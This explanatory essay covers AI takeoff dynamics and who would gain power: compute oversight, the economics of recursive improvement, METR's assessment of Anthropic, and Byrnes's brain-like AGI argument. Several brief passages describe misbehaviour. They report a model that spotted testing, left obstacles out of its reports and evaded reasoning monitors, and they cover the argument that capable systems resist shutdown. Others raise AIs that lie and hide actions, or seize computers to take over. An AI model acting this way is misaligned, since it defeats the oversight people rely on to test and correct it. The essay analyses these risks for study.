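If scale remains the deciding factor, few organisations can take part, and their data centres are too large to hide. Governments can then find the builders, inspect them and, as in New York, stop construction. Control of the result would depend mainly on who owns the chips.

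Better methods weaken oversight based on the size of training runs. A government that watched only for record runs would have missed much of the progress of 2025. Falling costs also mean that an ability only a few companies can afford now may be affordable to thousands several years later. A leader would have to keep improving to stay ahead, though even a short lead could be decisive in a contest such as cyber-defence.

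A system's motives come out of training and are harder to inspect than its data centre. Genewein and colleagues point to an old argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, since both help it achieve the goal. Researchers have theoretical designs for systems that accept correction, but no guarantee that these designs work in frontier models.

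Testing is also becoming less informative. OpenAI's safety assessment, which Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These findings make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though they don't prove that the model has harmful aims.

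One proposed answer is to build systems that only answer questions and pursue no goals of their own. Genewein and colleagues doubt that this removes the danger. A system trained purely to make accurate predictions could still improve its accuracy by steering its users towards questions that are easier to predict. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to let AI act without a person approving each step.

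## What happens to a leader's advantage when AI does the AI research?

A developer whose AI can do AI research can use it to turn a small lead into a larger one. The AI finds better algorithms, the developer uses them to train a better model, and that model does the next round of research. This cycle is recursive improvement, the fourth pathway in DeepMind's report. A rival that stays six months behind falls further behind in ability if each round takes less time than the last, but the same delay comes to matter very little if the rounds keep getting longer. Most estimates put AI research close to the boundary between these two cases.

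People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says AI is not there yet. Others apply it to any help AI gives to AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the term despite its title, and asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in chips, staff or other outside inputs. That is a separate question from whether AI can do all the research, because even fully automated research will slow down if each discovery is much harder than the one before. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design machines.

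### Three feedback loops

AI could improve the chips it runs on as well as its own software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and ways of using a finished model, the work technical staff at frontier developers do now. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots do the physical work too, from mining raw materials to building and running new factories.

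The software loop will probably start first, because all the work happens on computers and AI companies can generate the training data from their own workflows. Much of the knowledge behind chip technology passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and testing new chip technology takes physical experiments. The chip production loop has to wait for advanced robots. Forethought expects each loop to keep running when the next one starts, which gives three possible explosions: one driven by software alone, an "AI-technology" explosion that adds better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion that also adds more factories.

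| Explosion | Main delays | Odds that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States |
| AI-technology | Also many months to update factories and print new chips | About 75% | About 18 orders of magnitude | The same owners, with some influence for chip-making countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
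| Full-stack | Also years to build new factories | About 90% | About 23 orders of magnitude | Also countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states |

The odds assume that AI has already taken over the work, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the 90% does not mean that a full-stack explosion is 90% likely to happen. The figure is high because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and if they also improve the design of robots at all, output more than doubles. The evidence on chip technology is that each doubling of hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings in the computation a dollar buys, although Forethought expects the figure to be lower in future.

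An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 12 orders are a trillionfold increase. To reach this figure, Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts will take about 10^29 operations to train. A person learns with about 10^24, so matching the efficiency of human learning would gain five orders of magnitude. The other seven are a guess about how far software could exceed the brain's efficiency. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, 12 orders of magnitude would take about 12 years. In an explosion they could take much less time, and Forethought thinks it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so.

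The order of the loops and the last column of the table are worrying because the loop likely to start first needs the fewest participants. A company with a large stock of chips and the best algorithms could run a software explosion without help from a chip factory, a mine or a foreign government. It would need them again if software gains ran out, and Forethought finds it fairly plausible that a rapid software explosion would slow down after about three orders of magnitude. Progress would then depend on industries spread over many countries.

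### What decides whether progress speeds up

Economists describe research with an equation that is simple enough to use by hand:

dA/dt = c·E^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much AI work a developer gets from a given set of chips. The left-hand side is the speed at which A improves. E is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles progress, but if λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times the effort. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces.

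The most important number is r = λ/β, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research input. It can be estimated from historical growth rates. When A grows at a steady percentage rate, growth in effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of ideas, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E.

With human researchers, E grows only as fast as a company can hire. Once AI does the research, doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for E makes the percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A takes 2^(λ(1/r−1)) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if r is above 1, because the exponent is then negative, and longer if r is below 1. Even with r below 1, progress can jump when AI first takes over, because there is suddenly far more research effort,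 but the jump fades.

### A rival six months behind

Suppose two developers have the same number of chips and follow the same path, but one is six months ahead. Let λ be 1 and let the first doubling in software efficiency take six months. When the leader finishes that doubling, the rival is just starting it, so the leader's software is twice as efficient as the rival's. The table shows the position when the leader finishes its tenth doubling and its software is 1,024 times as efficient as at the start.

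| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten | Leader's advantage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.1 months | 3.1 years | About 6 times |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 28.5 months | 12.3 years | About 1.15 times |

The rival is exactly six months behind in every row, but the amount of progress the leader makes in six months varies. With r at 1.2, the leader completes more than two and a half doublings in its last six months, while with r at 0.8 it completes about a fifth of one. A fairly small difference in r, well within the uncertainty of any current estimate, determines whether the leader pulls away or the rival nearly catches up.

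Duplicated work weakens the effect. With r still at 1.2 but λ at 0.5, the leader's final advantage is about 3 times instead of 6.

A sixfold advantage in software efficiency would let the leader run six copies of an equally capable model for every one the rival runs, or train with six times the effective compute, but it would not make the leader's AI six times as clever.

The example assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, whether by imitation, hiring or theft, and that neither side buys more chips, though a leader with better products could probably afford to. It also assumes that software improves continuously, whereas new models take time to train. With r at 1.2, the tenth doubling takes less than the roughly three months that Forethought allows for training a new model, so the leader would have to train faster or find improvements that don't need a new model.

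r will not stay constant forever, either. If it stayed at 1.2, the equation would give infinitely efficient software after about four and a half years, so something must slow progress before then. If progress stopped at the leader's tenth doubling, the rival would catch up six months later. The advantage would then be temporary, unless the leader had used those months to do something the rival could not undo.

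### How large is r?

Forethought cites a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden that r for AI software is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The outcome varies enormously across this range. With r at 3.6, the leader in the example would finish ten doublings in about 15 months and be almost 300 times ahead. With r at 0.4, ten doublings would take about 9,000 years.

Cunningham and colleagues use a rougher method and estimate r at 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1. They also list other estimates of how fast algorithms improve. A newer one of tenfold a year would put r at about 2.1, and one of 2.5-fold a year would put it at about 0.8. Research effort is hard to measure too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six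 months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same progress in algorithms implies a lower r.

The most recent estimate comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli argues that a single r hides an important distinction, so his model separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip produces on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds that implausible.

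A software explosion needs both capability and efficiency to grow fast enough. If only efficiency grows, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability grows, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, well above the required 1, but the return on efficiency at only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he ran the model with different plausible inputs, 49% of the runs produced an explosion. That share was zero among the fifth of runs with the slowest growth in efficiency and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency inside frontier developers would therefore reduce the uncertainty most, and the developers could supply them.

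Tadepalli's 49% concerns whether the feedback eventually becomes strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether it is already that strong. In their model, it would be if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. This is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold.

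This suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining over that period. It is weaker evidence about the next few points, because the gain per point seems to be rising. Two members of the team, writing for METR (2026), list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Could a shortage of experiments stop it?

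In a software explosion, developers have only the chips that already exist. They need them both to run AI researchers and to carry out experiments, such as training a model with a new design to see whether it does better. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but may not allow more of the experiments that matter most. If researchers have to test an idea at close to the size of the best models, and the best models keep using all the compute available, the number of such tests stays the same however many AI researchers there are.

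Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate σ (sigma), which measures how easily chips and staff can replace each other. They based the estimate on how the companies' mix of the two changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance through better-designed experiments. If σ is below 1, the shortage eventually caps research effort, and an explosion would require percentage gains to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

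Their two models gave opposite results. When they measured research compute directly, σ was 2.58, so chips and researchers were good substitutes. When they counted the near-frontier experiments that the compute could support, σ was −0.10. Theory rules out a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

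Neither figure deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They acknowledge that this comes close to assuming a constant number of near-frontier experiments, the quantity their second model depends on. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split at OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

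Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that an explosion can slow down or fail even when r is above 1. In the standard equation, adding enough researchers can always speed up research. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to identify improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. AI experiments also have steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work.

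Better tools, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents, can raise this ceiling. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share their results immediately. If such tools improve as fast as the supply of AI research grows, the usual forecast of a technological explosion holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer or never happens. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but says researchers have barely studied how quickly the ceiling rises.

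Cunningham and colleagues review evidence that recent improvements in algorithms have mostly helped very large training runs. Developers with a fixed stock of chips might therefore get little out of even excellent new algorithms. But the pattern may exist because developers have been scaling up for years and so looked for algorithms that work at scale. With fixed chips, they might look for different ones.

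By contrast, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. However, their model includes advances in other fields and an economy that spends part of its growing output on more research. The paper therefore makes a good case that a shortage in one area need not stop overall growth, but a weaker case that software progress could become explosive with a fixed stock of chips.

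A more limited acceleration seems more plausible. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's computing costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which progress speeds up until it is limited by the parts AI cannot improve. They also think an acceleration is more likely in tasks where a computer can check the answer than in all tasks at once. A leader might then be years ahead in software but only slightly ahead in everything else.

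The dispute affects who would lead as well as how fast AI would improve. If better algorithms are enough, the developer whose AI does the best research pulls ahead. If progress is limited by experiments, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips, and a leader with fewer chips than its rivals could be overtaken.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the best evidence about what is happening inside a frontier developer. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

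METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

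METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae notes that this number is very uncertain. People still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The staff's own estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because a company does not move 12 times as fast just because each employee feels 12 times as productive.

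The headline figure could also be too high. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, making the latest year look faster by comparison. Even so, the result surprised close observers. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

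A doubled pace does not show whether r is above or below 1, because the first stages of automation should speed up research in either case. But it can widen a lead considerably. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and doubles its pace while its rival does not. After a year, the rival would need 18 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current position. Rivals can use AI in their research too, and the growth in OpenAI's use of AI coders suggests that at least one of them is doing so.

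Outsiders would also underestimate such a lead if they looked only at released products. Three of the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, and the company had so far used them only internally. The estimated speed-up was about 1.7 times based on released models alone and 1.9 times with the internal ones included.

METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is more direct evidence on the dispute about experiments than any of the economic models provides. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more data, and it is not confident in its conclusion. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

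METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. The company took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and both protect Anthropic's position. The public has to rely on METR's judgement, which deserves some trust because METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies do give it free access to their models.

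Anthropic's earlier reports were less informative about the acceleration. In May 2026, METR criticised the company's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report with other internal data and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

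Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the November assessment with the policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed from current ones. It did not say that the dramatic acceleration had already happened.

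## What if the missing method comes from studying the brain?

If today's methods stop improving before they reach superintelligence, the brain is an obvious place to look for the missing idea. A brain-like method might run on cheap hardware, and far more people could then use it than own large data centres.

### Borrowing from a brain and copying one

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that borrowing the brain's principles should take much less computing power than simulating its neurons. He compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication and get the same answer far more slowly. He later added the real example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that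 ran at about 3 megahertz. Programs that imitated it well enough to play its games ran on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s, but a programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to get it to full speed on a 3-gigahertz machine.

Builders of brain-like AI have to understand how a brain thinks, but they don't have to scan one, as they would for whole-brain emulation. Along the way, emulation research may supply some of the understanding they need.

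AI got the ideas for neural networks, learning from rewards, and the layout of convolutional networks from brain research. Convolutional networks, which led image recognition for years, were modeled on the visual cortex. Engineers have since moved far from the biology, and today's networks learn by a procedure that real neurons don't seem able to carry out in the same form.

Recent projects try to borrow more from the brain. SpikingBrain (2025), a Chinese language model, uses units that communicate in sparse pulses. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (2025) pairs a slow planning module with a fast one, to imitate how different parts of the brain work at different speeds. The Thousand Brains Project is developing Monty, which combines many copies of one learning unit. Each copy learns about objects by moving a sensor over them, as the developers think columns of the cortex do.

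Other researchers want to know why people learn from so little data. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* suggests that brains are extremely large networks trained very aggressively, which makes them poor at memorising but good at finding general rules. Size alone can't explain this. According to a calculation in the discussion of *Scaling hypothesis 2*, enlarging a language model without limit would cut the data it needs only about tenfold, while people need between a thousand and a million times less data than the models do.

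The gap between people and models may also be smaller than it looks. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) points out that a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has spent nearly two decades learning how the world works, which resembles the long first stage of a model's training. People also learn much less impressively when researchers give them tasks where everyday knowledge doesn't help. If experience explains most of the difference, the brain may not have a special learning method for AI researchers to find.

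### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes thinks that the brain has such a method and that discovering it would lead to superintelligence very suddenly. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) begins with the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has about 100 million similar units. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts random and acquires vision, language and reasoning from experience. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which is fairly small, and they changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same brain design can do physics and run companies.

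So at least one fairly compact, very general learning algorithm exists. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and none has led to a program that can do what a cortex does. Byrnes concludes that no one has discovered the algorithm yet. This is the strongest part of his argument, but it leaves open how long the search will take. The genome's size limits the length of the instructions, but short instructions can still be very hard to guess.

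Byrnes also claims that the algorithm would need little hardware. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and he estimates that each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. Counting each signal as one operation gives 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second. A program that used the brain's principles directly should need fewer. The RTX 4090, a high-end graphics processor (GPU) for gaming, performs about 8 × 10^13 operations a second. In 2023 he gave 75% odds that a single gaming PC of that time could run a human-level AGI at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years making the method efficient.

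Memory may be a tighter limit. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information. In 2024 he raised that estimate to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books. That is more than one gaming GPU can hold, but he kept his odds roughly the same. Another researcher, Jacob Cannell, thinks training would require about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory needed.

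Byrnes expects training to take little computation too. A person needs about 20 years of brain activity to become a competent engineer, only 20 times what she uses in a year of work. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022.

| Computation | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|
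| Training GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Twenty years of a human brain, at 10^14 a second | 6 × 10^22 |
| Byrnes's guess for training a human-level brain-like AI | 2 × 10^22 |
| Ten data-centre GPUs running for two weeks, at 10^15 a second each | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| One gaming GPU running for a year | 2.6 × 10^21 |

On these figures, a single gaming GPU would need more than seven years, although lower-precision arithmetic could shorten that considerably. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre GPUs, which would need a little over three weeks at full speed. The run would cost roughly $13,000 at 2025 prices.

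The most unusual step in Byrnes's argument is his estimate that it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a brain-like system that is just starting to look impressive to a superintelligent one. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that assumes progress through language models, puts the figure for the same gap at millions of person-years.

The difference arises because language models became useful early by imitating what people have written, but it is less clear how they would get far beyond it. A brain-like system would have to reach human level without imitation, as AlphaZero did. Byrnes argues that anything that could stop it above that level would probably have stopped it sooner. Once it reached human level, its developers could enlarge it, speed it up and copy it. If they got stuck, they could look for tricks in some 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain.

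Byrnes therefore expects the method to go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence within two years, and thinks a single training run might be enough. Recursive improvement could shorten this further, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He is much less certain about when the method will appear, and usually says 5 to 25 years.

### Hard to notice, then hard to contain

Under these assumptions, the first group to find the method could be tiny, and few outsiders would have a reason to watch it. It would not need investors to fund a data centre, and its engineers would have more important work than turning a half-working system into a product. METR could measure the acceleration at Anthropic because the company had a long series of models to compare, but a small group might go from toy programs to superintelligence without releasing anything or even using the system much internally.

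Once the method was known, almost nobody could be stopped from using it. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), he assumes that other groups would build their own brain-like AGI within a year or two of the first, and quite possibly within a few months.

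Oversight of large data centres would miss both the discovery and the copies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about 500 times Byrnes's guess. Ten data-centre GPUs draw roughly 10 kilowatts with their servers and cooling, while New York's halt on new data centres applies only to those of 50 megawatts or more. Governments could try to control the research, but much of it is done by people who test small models and publish the results. Byrnes thinks such control is so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. He notes that US export restrictions on an algorithm failed to stop it spreading and that a court struck them down.

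Even if the method were widely available, large developers would hold most of the capability again soon after they learned it, because they have far more chips. If one gaming GPU can run one human-level AI, a data centre with 100,000 chips, each ten times as fast, could run about a million.

Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring, because a capable enough AI could cause some harms even if others were stronger. A few AIs that could do original biology might be enough to create a pandemic. The owners of a million better-behaved AIs could fail to prevent it, just as governments have failed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

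He also thinks a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals combined, would be hard to avoid. A superintelligence that arrived suddenly would find poorly secured computers and many opportunities nobody else had taken, and each chip it seized would help it seize more. A rival only months behind might then be too late. The AI itself could also hold the advantage, in which case the group that trained it would have no more control than anyone else.

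A group with a large enough lead could keep the algorithm secret and use the extra time for safety tests. Byrnes thinks this would realistically give it months at best.

### Would it really be so sudden?

Highly profitable technologies rarely remain undiscovered for long once people are able to build them, so critics ask why nobody has found this one. Byrnes accepts the general pattern but points to exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in June 2025 despite a $1 million prize. Claude and a mathematician have since proved it. The example still supports his narrow point, because the problem went unsolved for 167 years, but a language model, the kind of system he regards as a dead end, helped to solve it.

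Another objection is that the choice of algorithm may matter less than he thinks. Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and the best roughly match it without clearly beating it. This suggests that performance depends mostly on scale. The neuroscientist Beren Millidge has also argued that machine learning has already found many of the principles the cortex uses.

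But the similar results are weaker evidence than they look, because all of these networks learn to predict much the same text in much the same way, so they may share a limit that comes from the approach. Byrnes also notes that transformers improved faster with scale than an older design did, so a change of algorithm can matter a lot.

A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a new method may arrive but expects developers to have a weak version first. They could combine it with language models or make up for its inefficiency by running it on a huge cluster. Somebody with a large data centre would then be able to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Language models took years to get working well, the comment argues, even though their central idea is simple enough to explain in about 30 pages.

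By the reply's estimate, AlphaZero's family of programs needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to play Go at a strongly superhuman level as at a skilled human level. If the same ratio held for a brain-like system that reached human level on ten GPUs, a strongly superhuman one would need 300 to 3,000. Many companies could afford that many GPUs, but they are too many to run in a basement.

Byrnes answers that a gradual rise would need a bottleneck that lets the method do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't see what that bottleneck would be. He also thinks that adding imitation would hold a brain-like system back, much as a student would learn less if she automatically repeated whatever her teacher said. The critics seem to have the stronger argument, because new methods usually work badly at first, and companies with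 spare data centres have good reason to use a promising method even then.

### What has happened since June 2025

Byrnes allowed at least five years for a brain-like breakthrough, so we can learn little about his main prediction from the lack of one by late 2026. His claims about language models are easier to check.

In February 2026, Byrnes told the podcast host Liron in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* that he should never have said language models would "plateau". He accepted that their recent abilities would have surprised him if anyone had forced him to guess beforehand, but he still expected permanent gaps in those abilities.

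Byrnes imagined sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. He doubted that they would build up science and technology as people did, because today's models cannot keep adding good new knowledge to their weights. Liron suggested that developers might have an AI take notes and then retrain it every few days. Byrnes doubted that language models could learn in this open-ended way, and added that if someone did make it work, the result would probably be less friendly than today's models.

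In July, Byrnes argued in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) that training with rewards supplies perhaps 0.01% of the information a model learns, even if it takes half of the computation. Critics replied that this small share may matter most, since facts about pastry shops, for example, take up space in a model but do little for its reasoning. In the discussion, Byrnes wrote that language models do not have a certain ability to figure things out, "not now and not ever". He admitted that he found it hard to turn this claim into concrete predictions, which makes it difficult to test.

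The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the hardest test so far of Byrnes's account. In July he said that experts could quickly understand the AI results in mathematics he had looked at within their existing frameworks. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis, although the attempt produced another new result. By November there was a proof. A proof that relies mostly on existing mathematics would fit Byrnes's account, while one that needed a large body of new theory would count heavily against it. Either way, the limit he describes now allows far more than most readers would have guessed in June 2025.

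He also expected language models to help researchers in roughly the way that search engines and programming tools do. That claim has held up less well, because it is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has about doubled, mostly because of AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that AGI may not be far away even if it needs a new paradigm, because the timing depends on how much has to change. A reader of the blog added that if scaling stopped working, all the large developers could start looking for a new method at once, with AI researchers of their own. Byrnes replies that he cares mainly about what happens after a brain-like method is found, whoever finds it.

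Who controls the result, however, depends heavily on who finds the method. A frontier developer could keep the method secret and immediately run it on hundreds of thousands of chips, so the discovery would at first concentrate power further. Discovery by a frontier developer now looks more likely than discovery by an unknown group, though the method would be just as hard to contain if it leaked.

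### Motives built from a reward function

A language model imitates text that records how people behave, so part of its character comes from ordinary human responses. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to lack that influence and to choose actions because they lead to a reward or a goal. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, the code that determines which outcomes count as good for the system. In people, according to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the drives, while the cortex learns largely from scratch.

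Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that reliably leads to good motives. Byrnes thinks the obvious reward functions would produce an AI that lies and hides what it has done whenever that benefits it. Testing would be less informative than for a model with fixed weights, because a system that keeps learning might later work out how to do something it couldn't do in the test. If the change from unimpressive to superintelligent took only months, researchers would have very little time to study systems of intermediate ability. When pressed in the interview, Byrnes reluctantly put the chance of disaster from AI at 90%.

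He is nevertheless looking for a solution in human social instincts. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he proposes starting with two drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes you feel good when someone you care about feels good, and "Approval Reward" makes you feel good when that person thinks well of you. Programmers could leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

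Each drive could go wrong in a powerful AI. Sympathy alone might lead it to keep everyone on a heroin drip, since that would make them feel good. The AI might also care about teddy bears, or fail to care about people. The desire for approval may keep people honest partly because they fear getting caught, which a superintelligence would have little reason to fear. Byrnes argues both sides of this. On the hopeful side, he argues that people also take pride in behaving well when nobody is watching, and that this pride might survive a large difference in power.

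Others think the problem may be easier. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests that people understand each other by mentally simulating each other, and that this already gives them a weak desire to satisfy each other's preferences. An AI that modelled people well might then be close to caring about what they want. But confidence tricksters understand their victims very well, so understanding people can't be enough to make an AI care about them.

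*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble ours, as long as it behaves safely whenever it has a chance to do serious harm. This is an easier target, but an AI could still pretend to share its designers' aims or look for loopholes in its own rules. Even a working reward function would protect people only from the systems whose builders used it, and in the low-compute scenario tens of thousands of groups could choose a different one.

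## How would a copied human brain become superintelligent, and who would own it?

A copied brain would inherit a particular person's motives, so no programmer would need to write its reward function. It would also inherit that person's limits, until whoever held the file and the computers sped it up, copied it or altered it.

An emulation reproduces the processes that cause a person's behaviour, not just the behaviour itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write in that person's style, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

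### Scanning a brain and tracing its wiring

The scan would destroy the brain, because the microscopes need preserved tissue in small pieces. They have to resolve details of about 15 nanometres to show every synapse. The best microscopes for living tissue resolve details of only about a micrometre, to a depth of about a millimetre, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong.

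There are two main ways to image the pieces. Electron microscopes can already resolve synapses, but they need tissue slices about 30 nanometres thick. djbinder estimates that imaging a human brain this way would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost roughly $100 billion. Expansion microscopy uses a gel that swells the tissue 16 to 24 times, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses. It can also label particular proteins, most of which an electron microscope can't tell apart. A human brain might take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion with this method, but that would require faster optics than anyone has yet combined with it. Finishing within a year would take 16,000 microscopes and as many workers as a large factory, so it would be hard to do in secret.

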